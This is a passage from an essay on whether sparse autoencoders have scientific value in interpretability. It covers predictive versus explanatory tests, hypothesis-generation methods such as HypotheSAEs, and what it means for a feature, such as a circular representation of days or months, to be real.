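False models can also predict very well. Shmueli mentions Ptolemaic astronomy, which puts the Earth at the centre of the universe. Navigators used it long after astronomers had rejected it. The theory that bad air causes disease is another case. Foul-smelling places did have more disease, and the sanitary reforms that the theory inspired often improved health.

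In a modern example, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*) trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, on simulated orbits of planets. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems that were not in its training data. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to predict the force on each planet. The predicted forces implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of solar systems. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) traces the problem partly to how much of the orbit's past the network receives as input. A transformer learned a Newtonian model based on forces when given only two steps of the orbit, but a model like Kepler's, which describes the orbit's shape, when given a long stretch.

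SAEs can fail in the same way. *SynthSAEBench* tested several designs on artificial activations built from 16,384 known directions. The Matching Pursuit SAE picks features one at a time to account for what the previous ones left over. It reconstructed the activations well by using the overlap between directions, but it did not learn the true directions. The Matryoshka SAE trains each nested part of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation on its own. It recovered the true directions best, but its reconstructions were poor.

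Models that give different explanations are also often about equally accurate. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses report the same facts but tell very different stories. With 30 candidate variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation. Many of these equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest, but they imply that different variables matter.

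More data of the same kind may never settle such a disagreement. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (McCormick, 2026) illustrates this with Gregor Mendel's peas. Mendel crossed round yellow peas with wrinkled green ones, and crossed the offspring with each other. In the next generation, round yellow, round green, wrinkled yellow and wrinkled green peas appeared in a ratio of about 9:3:3:1. Mendel's rules of inheritance predict this ratio, but so does a model that contains no genetics and tosses two weighted coins, one for shape and one for colour, each with a 3/4 chance of the dominant trait.

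The two models make different predictions when a breeder crosses a first-generation hybrid with a wrinkled green plant. Mendel's rules predict equal numbers of all four types, while the coins still give 9:3:3:1. The decisive test is still one of prediction, but under conditions that neither model was fitted to. In a comment published with Breiman's article, the statistician David Cox argued that the success of a theory is best judged by its ability to predict in new contexts. By that standard, the most damaging probing results for SAEs are those on shifted test data, where SAE probes often did worse than the baseline.

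### What an average leaves out

Most contests report a prediction score averaged over all cases, so a feature that improves prediction only for a rare group has almost no effect on the score. This is a problem for the argument that scientific value requires better prediction, which also assumes that the overall score will show any improvement.

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 cases, including 50 of a rare disease. The baseline gets 9,500 cases right, including only 10 of the 50. A sparse model gets all 50 right but gets 45 fewer of the other cases right, for a total of 9,495.

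| Cases | Baseline | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|
| Rare disease (50) | 10 right (20%) | 50 right (100%) |
| All others (9,950) | 9,490 right (95.4%) | 9,445 right (94.9%) |
| Total (10,000) | 9,500 right (95.00%) | 9,495 right (94.95%) |

The sparse model classifies fewer cases correctly overall, even though it has found something about the rare disease that the baseline almost entirely missed. Compared with the baseline, it gets 40 more cases of the rare disease right and 45 more of the other cases wrong, so the hospital should prefer it if missing the rare disease is more than 1.125 times as bad as another mistake.

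If doctors could recognize the group before making a prediction, they could use the sparse model for those 50 cases and the baseline for the rest. That would give 9,540 right answers, or 95.4%, so the sparse model would pass the demanding test as part of a combination. This benefit would not show up in the "quiver of arrows" test, where only one probe is used for each dataset. But nobody has shown that the 113 datasets contain such groups.

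If a researcher picks a subgroup after seeing the results, a sparse model's success in it may be due to chance. Suppose a sparse model and another model are equally accurate and disagree on 10% of 10,000 cases, with each equally likely to be right when they disagree. If the researcher divides the cases into 200 groups of 50, with five disagreements in each, the sparse model has a 1 in 32 chance of being right in all five disagreements in a given group. We should therefore expect this to happen in about six groups by chance. Reporting only those six would make the sparse model seem better at predicting those kinds of cases, even though it isn't.

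Luck of this sort is not a plausible explanation for the hospital's result, because the chance of the sparse model winning all 40 disagreements in the group is about one in a trillion. But a researcher can also make the mistake of defining the group by its results. For example, the sparse model is bound to win on "cases that only the sparse model got right". A subtler version of this mistake is to look through the model's successes, notice a trait that many of them share, and define the group by that trait. So many groups could be defined this way that nobody can say how surprising the result is.

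Fixing the group in advance removes this problem. The researcher defines the group using something other than the models' answers, such as a laboratory diagnosis, and specifies how to score the models. Because there is then only one comparison to make, a 40 to 0 result counts in full. The researcher should still report the 45 losses, since readers need them to judge the trade-off.

A group of cases that researchers notice only after a test can still give them a hypothesis to test on new cases. For example, the feature for ungrammatical sentences beat the other classifiers on the mislabelled ones, but Kantamneni and colleagues looked for this pattern only after the feature had led them to suspect the labels, so it is still a hypothesis. The next step would be to choose the feature and the comparison in advance, then repeat the test on another dataset with known labelling errors.

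### Better, no worse, or worse but informative

Arguments about SAEs often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The strongest is that a sparse model predicts better than the baseline. A weaker claim is that it predicts at most a stated margin worse than the baseline, a standard called non-inferiority in drug trials. The third is that it predicts worse but people learn something new from it.

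The hospital example can support a claim of "no worse", depending on how much loss of accuracy the hospital will tolerate. Suppose the two models differ only on the 85 cases that one got right and the other got wrong. The sparse model's accuracy is then 0.05 percentage points lower, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.23 points lower to 0.13 points higher. If the hospital had decided beforehand to tolerate a loss of half a percentage point, the sparse model would qualify. If it had set the limit at a tenth of a point, the data would be insufficient to decide whether the model qualifies.

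The researcher has to set the margin before seeing the results, for the same reason as with subgroups. A finding of "no significant difference" does not show that a model is no worse, because a small test can easily miss a real loss. With 1,000 cases and the same rates of disagreement, the interval would run from about 0.6 points lower to 0.5 points higher. The difference would still not be significant, but the hospital could no longer rule out a loss of more than half a point.

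SAEs would often have scientific value if they predicted no worse than other methods. If two classifiers were about equally accurate, a doctor might well prefer one with 16 correctly named inputs to one with 3,500 inputs that people can't name. Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether SAE probes improved the results, but did not test whether the probes stayed within a preset margin of the other methods' performance.

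The claim that an SAE predicts worse but is still informative needs evidence other than its prediction score. For example, the Google DeepMind team discovered through an SAE feature that only the harmless training examples contained questions. Anyone can check this by counting question marks, and the result doesn't depend on how well the SAE predicts.

Researchers also need to describe such findings accurately. McCormick argues that partial evidence is valuable when researchers label it as partial, since it can rule out some explanations and suggest what data to collect next. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) asks researchers to specify whether a claim is descriptive, predictive, causal or mechanistic, and which alternatives remain open. If a feature helped someone notice a fact about a dataset, that supports a descriptive claim but doesn't show that the network uses the feature.

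### The case for insisting on prediction

The best argument for the demanding view is that weaker standards have repeatedly let researchers fool themselves. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial data. Three of them reconstructed the data well, explaining about 71% of the variance, but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Features that people can name are no guarantee that an SAE has found the true ones either, because SAEs with some parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. Kantamneni and Engels also found that their own case studies looked promising only until they tried better baselines.

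The hepatitis data show that a bad explanation can look convincing when nobody checks its predictions. Analysts usually interpret a logistic regression by looking for the coefficients that are largest relative to their uncertainty, which here belonged to measurements 7 and 11. A model with only those two measurements had an error rate of 22.9%, worse than the 20.6% from predicting that every patient would survive. Breiman concluded that a model only slightly better than such a trivial guess deserves little trust about which variables matter.

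If researchers can always call a feature "informative" when it predicts worse than the alternatives, no result will count against SAEs. Requiring better prediction helps guard against this because, as Shmueli points out, a prediction is easier to contradict than an explanation. Orgad and colleagues add that machine learning researchers usually have to show gains on established benchmarks, while interpretability research has no clear signals of success. They also see a practical gain as evidence that a finding reflects the model and is not an artefact of the analysis.

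This strongly supports requiring tests that a feature can fail, but much less strongly supports making predictive accuracy the only test. The statistician Brad Efron, another commentator on Breiman's article, warned that when comparing methods it is easy to cheat without meaning to, by choosing favourable examples or putting less effort into the old method than the new one. The partly random SAEs in Korznikov and colleagues' experiments also scored 0.69 on probing, close to the trained ones' 0.72. A good probing score is therefore as misleading as a good interpretability score when there is no fair baseline to compare it with.

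Scientists also make predictions that no accuracy score covers. Evolutionary theory makes predictions that can fail, so Shmueli seems too generous to the critics of prediction in listing it as a theory that advanced science although nobody could test its predictive accuracy. In 2004, for example, palaeontologists found *Tiktaalik*, a fish with limb-like fins, after searching rocks of the age in which the theory led them to expect such an animal. This was a single prediction about where to look, and nobody would judge it by an average over thousands of cases. Twenty years after Breiman's article, the statistician Robert Kass objected in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had mistaken one component of science for the whole.

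Shmueli recommends deciding on a study's goal in advance and reporting both how well a model explains and how well it predicts. The best available predictor then serves as a benchmark, and a model that predicts much worse leaves a lot unexplained. For an SAE, a large gap would mean that the chosen features miss usable information in the activation about the label. That is a good reason to doubt that the dictionary fully describes what the network represents, but someone can still use one of its features to make a specific claim and test it directly.

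## Finding concepts nobody specified in advance

In the comparisons that SAEs lost, somebody had chosen the concept in advance. Each of the 113 probing datasets came with a question, and every steering attempt in AxBench had a target concept. Peng and colleagues think this explains the results. They accept that SAEs may be a poor tool for detecting a concept that a person can already specify, steering towards it or removing it from a model. They think SAEs are much better suited to questions whose answer is a concept, such as what makes people click on a headline, or what a language model represents while it adds two numbers.

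Peng and colleagues call a concept "unknown" if the researcher could not have named it beforehand as the answer to the question. The concept itself may be familiar. For example, a researcher who knows what surprise is may not know that headlines expressing surprise get more clicks. This sense of "unknown" is much weaker than "new to science", since a finding that is new to the researcher may already be in textbooks.

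A probe needs labels before it can learn anything, while an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts that a researcher can search for ones that fit the question. Errors in SAE features also do less damage here, because the features only suggest ideas to test. A "surprise" feature that misses half of the surprised headlines would be a bad detector, but it could still give someone the idea that surprise matters. A person or a language model can then label headlines for surprise without using the SAE, and a misleading idea should fail at that stage.

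The distinction fits the results so far, but Peng and colleagues drew it after seeing those results, and from only a few of them. Their main positive evidence comes from two projects. One used a close relative of the SAE to trace how a language model writes rhymes and does sums, and the other was by the same five authors. They also acknowledge a rival view that the most important problems involve known concepts, which would make success at discovery matter less. Still, researchers can test the distinction by checking whether SAEs do well against other methods when the task is discovery, as it implies they should.

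### How HypotheSAEs turns features into hypotheses

*Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025) introduced HypotheSAEs, a method for finding what in a text predicts an outcome. It takes a collection of texts with outcomes attached, such as headlines and their click rates, and produces a list of plain-language descriptions, such as "mentions being surprised or shocked".

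1. **Learn the features.** An embedding model turns each text into a list of 1,536 numbers, and the researchers train a TopK SAE on these lists. Each code therefore describes a whole text instead of one token. The dictionaries are tiny by the standards of language model SAEs, with 4,096 features for speeches in Congress and 288 for headlines.
2. **Select the predictive ones.** A regression predicts the outcome from all the features, with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. The researchers set the penalty so that only 20 features keep a coefficient other than zero.
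3. **Put them into words.** GPT-4o reads ten texts on which a feature is strongly active and ten on which it is weakly active, and describes what sets the first group apart. The researchers collect three descriptions and keep the one that best matches the feature on 200 texts.
4. **Test the sentences.** A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, reads held-out texts and marks whether each sentence is true of each text. A second regression predicts the outcome from these marks alone. A sentence counts as a significant finding if its p-value is below 0.0025, which is 0.05 divided by the 20 sentences.

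A feature could predict the outcome while the sentence describing it does not. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on how much the translation can lose. Let $S$ be the gap in the average outcome between texts that have a property and texts that don't, for an outcome between 0 and 1. Then

$$S_{\text{sentence}} \ge S_{\text{feature}} - \frac{1 - \min(\text{precision}, \text{recall})}{\min(\Pr[\text{sentence false}],\ \Pr[\text{feature silent}])}$$

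Precision is how often the feature is active when the sentence is true, and recall is how often the sentence is true when the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 5% of texts and has a gap of 0.20. If precision and recall are both 0.9, the loss is at most 0.1/0.95, or about 0.105, so the sentence must have a gap of at least 0.095. If both are 0.75, the possible loss is 0.26, which is larger than the feature's gap, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sentence has any gap. The significant headline sentences had gaps of only 0.09 to 0.26, so the theorem is more useful as a reason to want accurate descriptions than as a guarantee, and the actual check happens in step 4.

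### What the numbers contain

The researchers first tested whether the method could recover known topics. They used Wikipedia articles and bills from Congress that people had already sorted by topic, and labelled each text 1 if it belonged to any of the five most common topics and 0 otherwise. A method is given the texts with only these labels and has to identify the individual topics. A harder version used 15 topics. The score is the F1 between each true topic and the method's best-matching sentence.

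They then turned to three real questions: which of two headlines for the same article gets more clicks, what predicts the star rating of a restaurant review on Yelp, and what distinguishes Republican from Democratic speeches. There were three rivals:

- BERTopic groups the embeddings into clusters, which a language model then names.
- NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome and has a language model name its units.
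- HypoGeniC shows labelled examples to a language model, asks it for hypotheses, and asks for more based on the examples it got wrong.

| Task | Score | HypotheSAEs | BERTopic | NLParam | HypoGeniC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 5 topics | F1 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Wikipedia, 15 topics | F1 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Bills, 5 topics | F1 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| Headlines | Significant, of 20 | 15 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
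| Yelp reviews | Significant, of 20 | 15 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
| Congress speeches | Significant, of 20 | 15 | 10 | 8 | 5 |

Movva and colleagues summarise these results by saying that HypotheSAEs had an F1 at least 0.06 higher than any rival's and about twice as many significant findings. The F1 lead is an average over the three tasks, and on the bills the lead over BERTopic was only 0.02. HypotheSAEs had 45 significant findings out of 60, while the rivals had 24, 23 and 20. Much of that lead comes from the headlines. On the other two datasets together, HypotheSAEs had 30 and BERTopic had 22.

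On the Congress speeches, HypoGeniC had the advantage of more time and money than HypotheSAEs. It took almost ten hours and cost $11, even though it saw only 20,000 of the 114,000 training speeches, while HypotheSAEs took 18 minutes and cost $1.29. But HypoGeniC proposed its hypotheses with a weaker model, its default GPT-4o-mini, while HypotheSAEs used GPT-4o to put the SAE features into words.

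Chance can't explain 45 significant findings at such a strict threshold, but the count is weak evidence of how much they matter. One of the Congress findings was "discusses economic growth or growth rates", although speeches that did so were only one percentage point more likely to be Republican. Six of the 15 Yelp findings were about bad service or unpleasant staff. With 10,000 held-out reviews, several versions of the same idea can each be significant.

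The headline findings are more impressive because other researchers had already studied the data closely. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* compares its 15 hypotheses with five from an earlier study that also used a language model. The earlier five predicted the more popular headline with an AUC of 0.59. Adding the 15 new hypotheses raised the AUC to 0.70, and all 15 remained significant. The website had shown readers different headlines at random, so differences in clicks were due to the headlines. But two headlines for the same article usually differ in many ways, so the data don't show that surprise caused the extra clicks.

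### A finding that held-out data could not catch

On the HypotheSAEs list, the strongest sign of a Republican speech was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", with a gap of 0.30. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (Sengupta, S I and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is misleading because the phrase belongs to routine procedure, which the majority party controls, and the Republicans had the majority. When the researchers tested the phrase on speeches from an earlier Congress with a Democratic majority, the relationship reversed.

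Movva and colleagues used speeches from 2005 to 2007, when Republicans controlled both houses. Any held-out sample from those years would have confirmed the finding. The finding was true of those speeches, but it would mislead anyone who wanted to know how Republicans talk in other years. BERTopic found the same phrase, so the problem isn't specific to SAEs.

*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) proposes a partial remedy in which the regression in step 2 accounts for background variables that the researcher names, such as the majority party. This would work only if the data included speeches from Congresses controlled by each party and someone had already thought of the majority party as a possible explanation.

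### Rediscovering parts of scenes, fish and butterflies

Researchers have made similar searches with protein, cell and image models. Images are a convenient test because people have already outlined and labelled what is in many of them. In *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders*, Beattie, Stevens and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model that learns without labels. Each activation describes one of 256 patches of an image. They checked whether any features matched the labelled objects in ADE20K, a collection of everyday scenes.

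The comparison was between a standard SAE and three older ways of splitting up data. K-means assigns each activation to the nearest of 16,384 clusters. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which the activations vary most. Semi-nonnegative matrix factorization (SemiNMF) builds each activation by adding parts, never subtracting them.

| Method | Average precision | Classes with a good match | Purity |
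|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.224 | 26% | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.093 | 8% | 0.61 |
| SemiNMF | 0.088 | 8% | 0.70 |
| K-means | 0.031 | 3% | 0.80 |

Average precision measures how well a class's best feature ranks patches of that class above all other patches, and a class has a good match if this score reaches 0.3. Purity uses only the 16 patches on which a feature is strongest. K-means had the highest purity but came last on every other measure, which suggests that many of its clusters are pure but cover only a small part of a class. A more elaborate SAE, combining the Matryoshka and TopK designs, found a good match for 58% of the classes.

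The SAE also had more chances than PCA to match each class, because its best match came from 16,384 features, while PCA's came from 256 components. This can't be the whole explanation, because k-means had as many clusters as the SAE had features.

Beattie and colleagues next trained SAEs on 56,300 photographs of fish and found good matches for seven of ten labelled body parts. Parts that covered more of the images were easier to find, which is a drawback for discovery because rare structures are more likely than common ones to have escaped notice.

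The last test came closest to a scientific question. Some species of *Heliconius* butterfly have evolved to look almost identical, and biologists have spent decades working out the small differences that tell them apart. The researchers took three pairs of lookalikes and ranked features by how well each one's strongest value in an image separated the two species:

$$\text{selectivity} = 2\,\left|\frac{U}{n_1 n_2} - 0.5\right|$$

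Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of images of each species, and $U$ counts the image pairs, one from each species, in which the first species has the higher value. The fraction is therefore an AUC, and selectivity runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect separation. One author, a butterfly expert, examined the top five features for each pair of species. The first-ranked feature matched a known trait, such as the fringe of the hindwing, in all three cases. Of the top five features, 60–100% matched known traits.

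Beattie and colleagues say they validated an instrument and did not discover new biology. That seems right, although the validation is weaker for the butterflies than for the scenes, because the expert knew which traits to look for and the butterfly test included no other method for comparison. A probe trained to separate the two species might have pointed to the same patches of wing.

### Discovery has baselines too

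Simple probes have matched some of the discoveries first credited to SAEs, such as the punctuation cue in the ChatGPT dataset and many of the mislabelled sentences in CoLA. However, a probe has the disadvantage of mixing everything that predicts the label into one direction. NLParam, which is roughly a probe with several units, each of them named, found far fewer significant hypotheses than HypotheSAEs.

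Language models are now the more serious competitor to sparse features. Movva and colleagues argued in early 2025 that a model could look at only a few examples at a time, so it would struggle to find patterns across a large dataset. Since then, researchers have built agents that can write code, run statistical tests and revise a hypothesis based on the results. One of these, Sengupta and colleagues' ExperiGen, found two to four times as many significant hypotheses as earlier methods, including HypotheSAEs. Data scientists who reviewed the hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's, compared with 20–25% of those from earlier methods.

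ExperiGen can also find patterns that an SAE trained on text cannot. On a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, it found that the first reply succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. No text feature could have revealed this difference, because the text of a reply doesn't show when it was posted.

Sengupta and colleagues also found that, on eight of ten tasks, predictions based on HypotheSAEs hypotheses were less accurate on ordinary test data than GPT-4o's answers without any hypotheses. This is weaker evidence against SAEs than it looks, because the comparison again measures only prediction, and GPT-4o can guess which headline is more popular without explaining why.

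Qian, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *HypoForge*, compared methods for discovery by checking how many of a benchmark's reference hypotheses each could produce. HypotheSAEs matched 21% of them, while a language model given only the question and the data matched 52%. The benchmark's datasets have between 200 and 1,750 examples, which is very little for training a dictionary. With so few texts, a researcher could instead use an SAE trained on a large outside collection, as in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025). The language model may also have had an unfair advantage, because people have written a great deal about fake reviews and persuasive arguments, two of the benchmark's subjects, and it might have recalled some of the answers.

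*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compared two methods for finding differences between two language models without deciding in advance what to look for. Both methods used the models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In one, a language model described the differences between each pair of answers, then grouped and summarised them. The other used an SAE on a third model to identify features that were active more often on one model's answers. The two methods' hypotheses were about equally accurate on new prompts and about equally interesting.

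The two methods differed mainly in level of detail. Google had released a preview version of one of its Gemini models, and its answers used tables in 13.9% of cases, up from 0.7%. The language model method reported that the preview "uses tables to present organized and structured information". The SAE method reported more pipe and hyphen characters, which are used to draw such tables. Only the SAE method explicitly reported that the preview also used more mathematical notation. In another pair, one model's answers averaged 68 tokens and the other's 496, and only the language model method reported this difference.

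SAEs may have more of an advantage when there is more to compare. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that SAE hypotheses held up more often than those of language model baselines when the task was to find what set one model apart from several others, and about equally often when there were only two models to compare. Summarising many answers at once may lose small differences that an SAE can count.

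The strongest recent result for SAEs comes from the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate and betray each other. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a language model's play changed during training. They asked a language model judge which of two short extracts came from later in training, first without a hypothesis about the change and then with one. A hypothesis passed if it significantly improved the judge's answers. Of the hypotheses built from groups of related SAE features, 26 of 29 passed, compared with 9 of 20 based on single features and 3 of 14 from a language model that had read summaries of the games.

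This test suited the SAE because one of the two extracts was chosen to show the behaviour in question, and each was 250 tokens long, from games of about 50,000 tokens. An extract of that length can show a habit such as writing "Wait" to correct a mistake, but may not reveal a plan to betray an ally.

### What a fair discovery contest would count

A fair comparison would give every method the same texts, the same language model for proposing and naming concepts, and the same number of guesses. It would report running costs separately, since low cost is one of the clearest advantages of HypotheSAEs. It is harder to decide what should count as a discovery.

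The contest should also test each hypothesis under conditions that differ from those in which the method found it, because the unanimous consent example shows that significant results on held-out data are not enough. *Searching for What Matters* (2026) goes further with a benchmark that scores hypotheses on 60,000 samples taken after an intervention and requires them to get the size of the effect right to within 10%. Scoring effect sizes would also stop a one-point difference from counting as much as a thirty-point one.

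A method should get credit for discovery only for what it learned from the data. Sengupta and colleagues ran a version of ExperiGen in which the language model proposed hypotheses without seeing any example texts, though the system still tested them on the data. It found 5 significant hypotheses about headlines, compared with 18 for the full system. So a method that finds 5 may have learned little that a language model couldn't have guessed without seeing the examples. *Before the Action* (2026) addresses the related problem of leaked answers. Its 988 cases reconstruct the information experts had before they reached a conclusion, with checks that the cases don't include the conclusion or later information.

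The contest also needs to count what a method misses, which is possible only if someone has planted something to find. Kempf and colleagues included a model trained to assume that its user was female. Neither method found this assumption. It never appeared explicitly in the answers, so any method that reads only answers had little chance of finding it. An SAE that used the altered model's own activations might have done better, but a contest limited to outputs can't test this.

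Finally, somebody has to be able to use the result. Yan and colleagues found that even SAE features that people considered interesting could hinder them in practice, as could most of the language model's hypotheses. A subset of the SAE hypotheses did help. They also used what they learned to rewrite the instructions for a model that had not been through the training, and its score in the game rose by 14.2%.

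That is one of the few cases in which anyone has followed up such findings with a new experiment. Sengupta and colleagues ran another, on a hypothesis from ExperiGen that involved no SAE. The hypothesis was that more people would complete a company's sign-up form if it was centred and had a soft shadow. The company showed the new design to a random half of its visitors, and 15,100 people signed up, compared with 3,400 for the old one. Movva and colleagues tested their hypotheses only on held-out parts of existing datasets. A similar experiment on headlines would be easy to run. Researchers could write pairs of headlines that differ only in whether they express surprise, and show each reader one at random.

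## What it means for a feature to be real

A hypothesis about headlines can be true even if the feature that suggested it is an artefact, because researchers test the hypothesis without the SAE. Claims about the features themselves do depend on whether the features are real, and it is easy to move from one such claim to another without noticing. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) observes that SAE features are active in more consistent contexts than neurons, and suggests that SAEs may therefore be learning the true variables behind the network's computation. The observation is about which inputs activate a feature, and it could be right even if the suggestion about how the network works is false.

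*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out that the word "feature" can refer either to a vehicle, the thing inside the network that carries information, or to the content, what the information is about. A feature could be a good vehicle and still be labeled with the wrong content.

### Four claims in the same words

Someone who says that a "Tuesday" feature is real may be making any of four claims.

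| Claim | What it says | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The inputs that activate the feature share a property: they mention Tuesday | On new text, the feature is often active without Tuesday or silent with it |
| Activation | The activations themselves set Tuesday apart, and the SAE did not impose the division | Other ways of examining the same activations show no cluster, gap or direction there |
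| Computation | The network uses the feature to produce its output | Changing the feature leaves the output as it was, or changes it in ways unrelated to Tuesday |
| World | A pattern the feature points to, such as quieter shops on Tuesdays, exists outside the text | Sales records show no such pattern |

The input claim can hold without the activation claim. The activation must contain some trace of whatever a feature detects, but the feature can draw a boundary that isn't in the activation. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained SAEs on points from a circle. The SAEs divided the circle into arcs, with a feature for each, and the number of arcs depended on the dictionary's size (4, 8 or 24 features). If the points were evenly spaced and represented times of day, the label "early afternoon" might predict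 one feature's activity almost perfectly on new points, even though the points would have no gap at noon or at three o'clock. Features from untrained networks, which the next section covers, raise a similar problem.

For months of the year, the activation claim can hold without the computation claim. Several language models arrange the months in a circle in activation space, in calendar order. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found this circle in Llama-3.1-8B. But when asked for the month six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, using the same neurons as for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February, instead of moving six places around the circle. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the activation from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied from the months question into "6+8=",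 it usually answered 14 (or, oddly, 114), and never a month.

A claim that a model uses a feature in computation therefore has to specify which computation. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the model that Feucht and colleagues later studied. They changed the activation's position on the circle at the day or month token and replaced the rest of the activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Both results can be true, because a model can get the month from the circle and then do the addition elsewhere.

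A network can also use a feature that misleads people about the world. A network trained on the dataset in which a final full stop identified the texts by ChatGPT would probably learn to rely on the full stop, and removing the feature that represents it would sharply reduce the network's accuracy. But it would be wrong to conclude from this feature that people don't end their writing with full stops.

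One of these claims can be true of a feature when another is false. The "surprise" feature for headlines could lead to a true finding about readers even if the embedding model did not use it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes another such case. Researchers often test an SAE by comparing the direction that a feature adds with a known direction in the network, but the encoder determines when the feature is active. A feature can therefore have the right direction and still fail to activate on the inputs it should detect.

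### When a feature is not a single direction

The usual picture of superposition treats each underlying feature as one direction, with a single number for its strength. A circle needs two numbers. Of course, any two directions span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a definition that separates a truly two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones plotted together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation of its coordinates splits it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of these conditions:

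- The parts are independent, so that $p(a, b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The parts belong to separate groups of inputs that never occur together, as with breeds of dog that each have their own direction.

A full circle meets neither condition. If its radius is 1 and the horizontal position is $x$, the vertical position must be $\sqrt{1 - x^2}$ or $-\sqrt{1 - x^2}$, however you rotate the circle. Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how closely each feature fits them.

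"Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find circular representations of days, months and years in GPT-2. It grouped the features of an SAE dictionary by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored each group. The groups for days, months and years ranked 9th, 28th and 15th out of 1,000. The circles appeared only when the features in a group were combined.

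SAEs cut up circles because doing so lowers the training loss. Take a circle of radius 1 and $N$ features pointing in evenly spaced directions. The cheapest code that reconstructs a point exactly uses the two nearest features, and averaged over the circle, its L1 penalty is

$$\lambda\,\frac{\tan(\pi/N)}{\pi/N}$$

The sparsity penalty is $1.27\lambda$ for 4 features, $1.05\lambda$ for 8 and $1.01\lambda$ for 24. The reconstruction is perfect in each case, so the extra features add no information about the circle and only lower the penalty. The simple encoder of an SAE can't produce these codes exactly for 8 or 24 features, but the SAEs that Michaud and colleagues trained showed the same tendency.

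It's less clear how much this matters in real networks. The SAEs stopped dividing the toy data ever more finely when it also varied in distance from the centre, as weekday activations do. But Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, trained five SAE designs on Llama-3.1-8B and found features that each responded to particular days. They conclude that only the group of features carries the geometric meaning, and suggest that steering with one feature often works badly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

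### Seven points or a ring

Whether the pieces, the circle, or both are real depends partly on what the points between the days represent. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "very early on Tuesday" moved Mistral's activations slightly towards Monday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Bhalla and colleagues steered an activation from Wednesday to Thursday and saw the model's output change smoothly.

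Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the spaces between the days more thoroughly, mostly in Llama-3.1-8B, and found little there:

- Clock times moved the activation by at most 6.3° around the ring, although neighbouring days are 44° to 60° apart. Phrases that had nothing to do with time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far.
- Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour that the model predicted for a train by less than two minutes. An equally large push in a direction outside the ring changed it by one to two hours.
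- Sentences that were unsure between two days did not produce activations between them. The activations stayed in line with one of the days and moved towards the centre.
- In ordinary web text, the activations formed seven clusters once the researchers had subtracted the shift that the preceding words gave to all seven days alike.

When Gupta and colleagues steered around the ring in an early layer, the model's output also changed in steps, with little change near each day and rapid change in between. The change was smooth only when they steered close to the output, which may explain what Bhalla and colleagues saw. Gupta and colleagues don't regard the circular arrangement as spurious. They note that weekdays are a discrete concept, so continuous ones such as colour or temperature might give different results.

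### Dennett's real patterns

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) asks whether beliefs are real, and starts with a simpler case. A picture has 900 dots, each row alternates ten black dots with ten white, and some of the dots are then flipped at random. Describing the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Stating the rule and listing the exceptions may be shorter. With the best possible coding, the exceptions take about 73 bits if 1% of the dots are flipped, 730 if 25% are, and the full 900 if half are, at which point the rule saves nothing. Dennett proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anybody has found that description.

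The length of a description has to include the bits needed to specify its scheme. Short names like "A" and "B" work for a few pictures, but a scheme with a name for every possible picture needs names 900 bits long. By this measure, an infinitely large dictionary that gives every activation its own feature compresses nothing.

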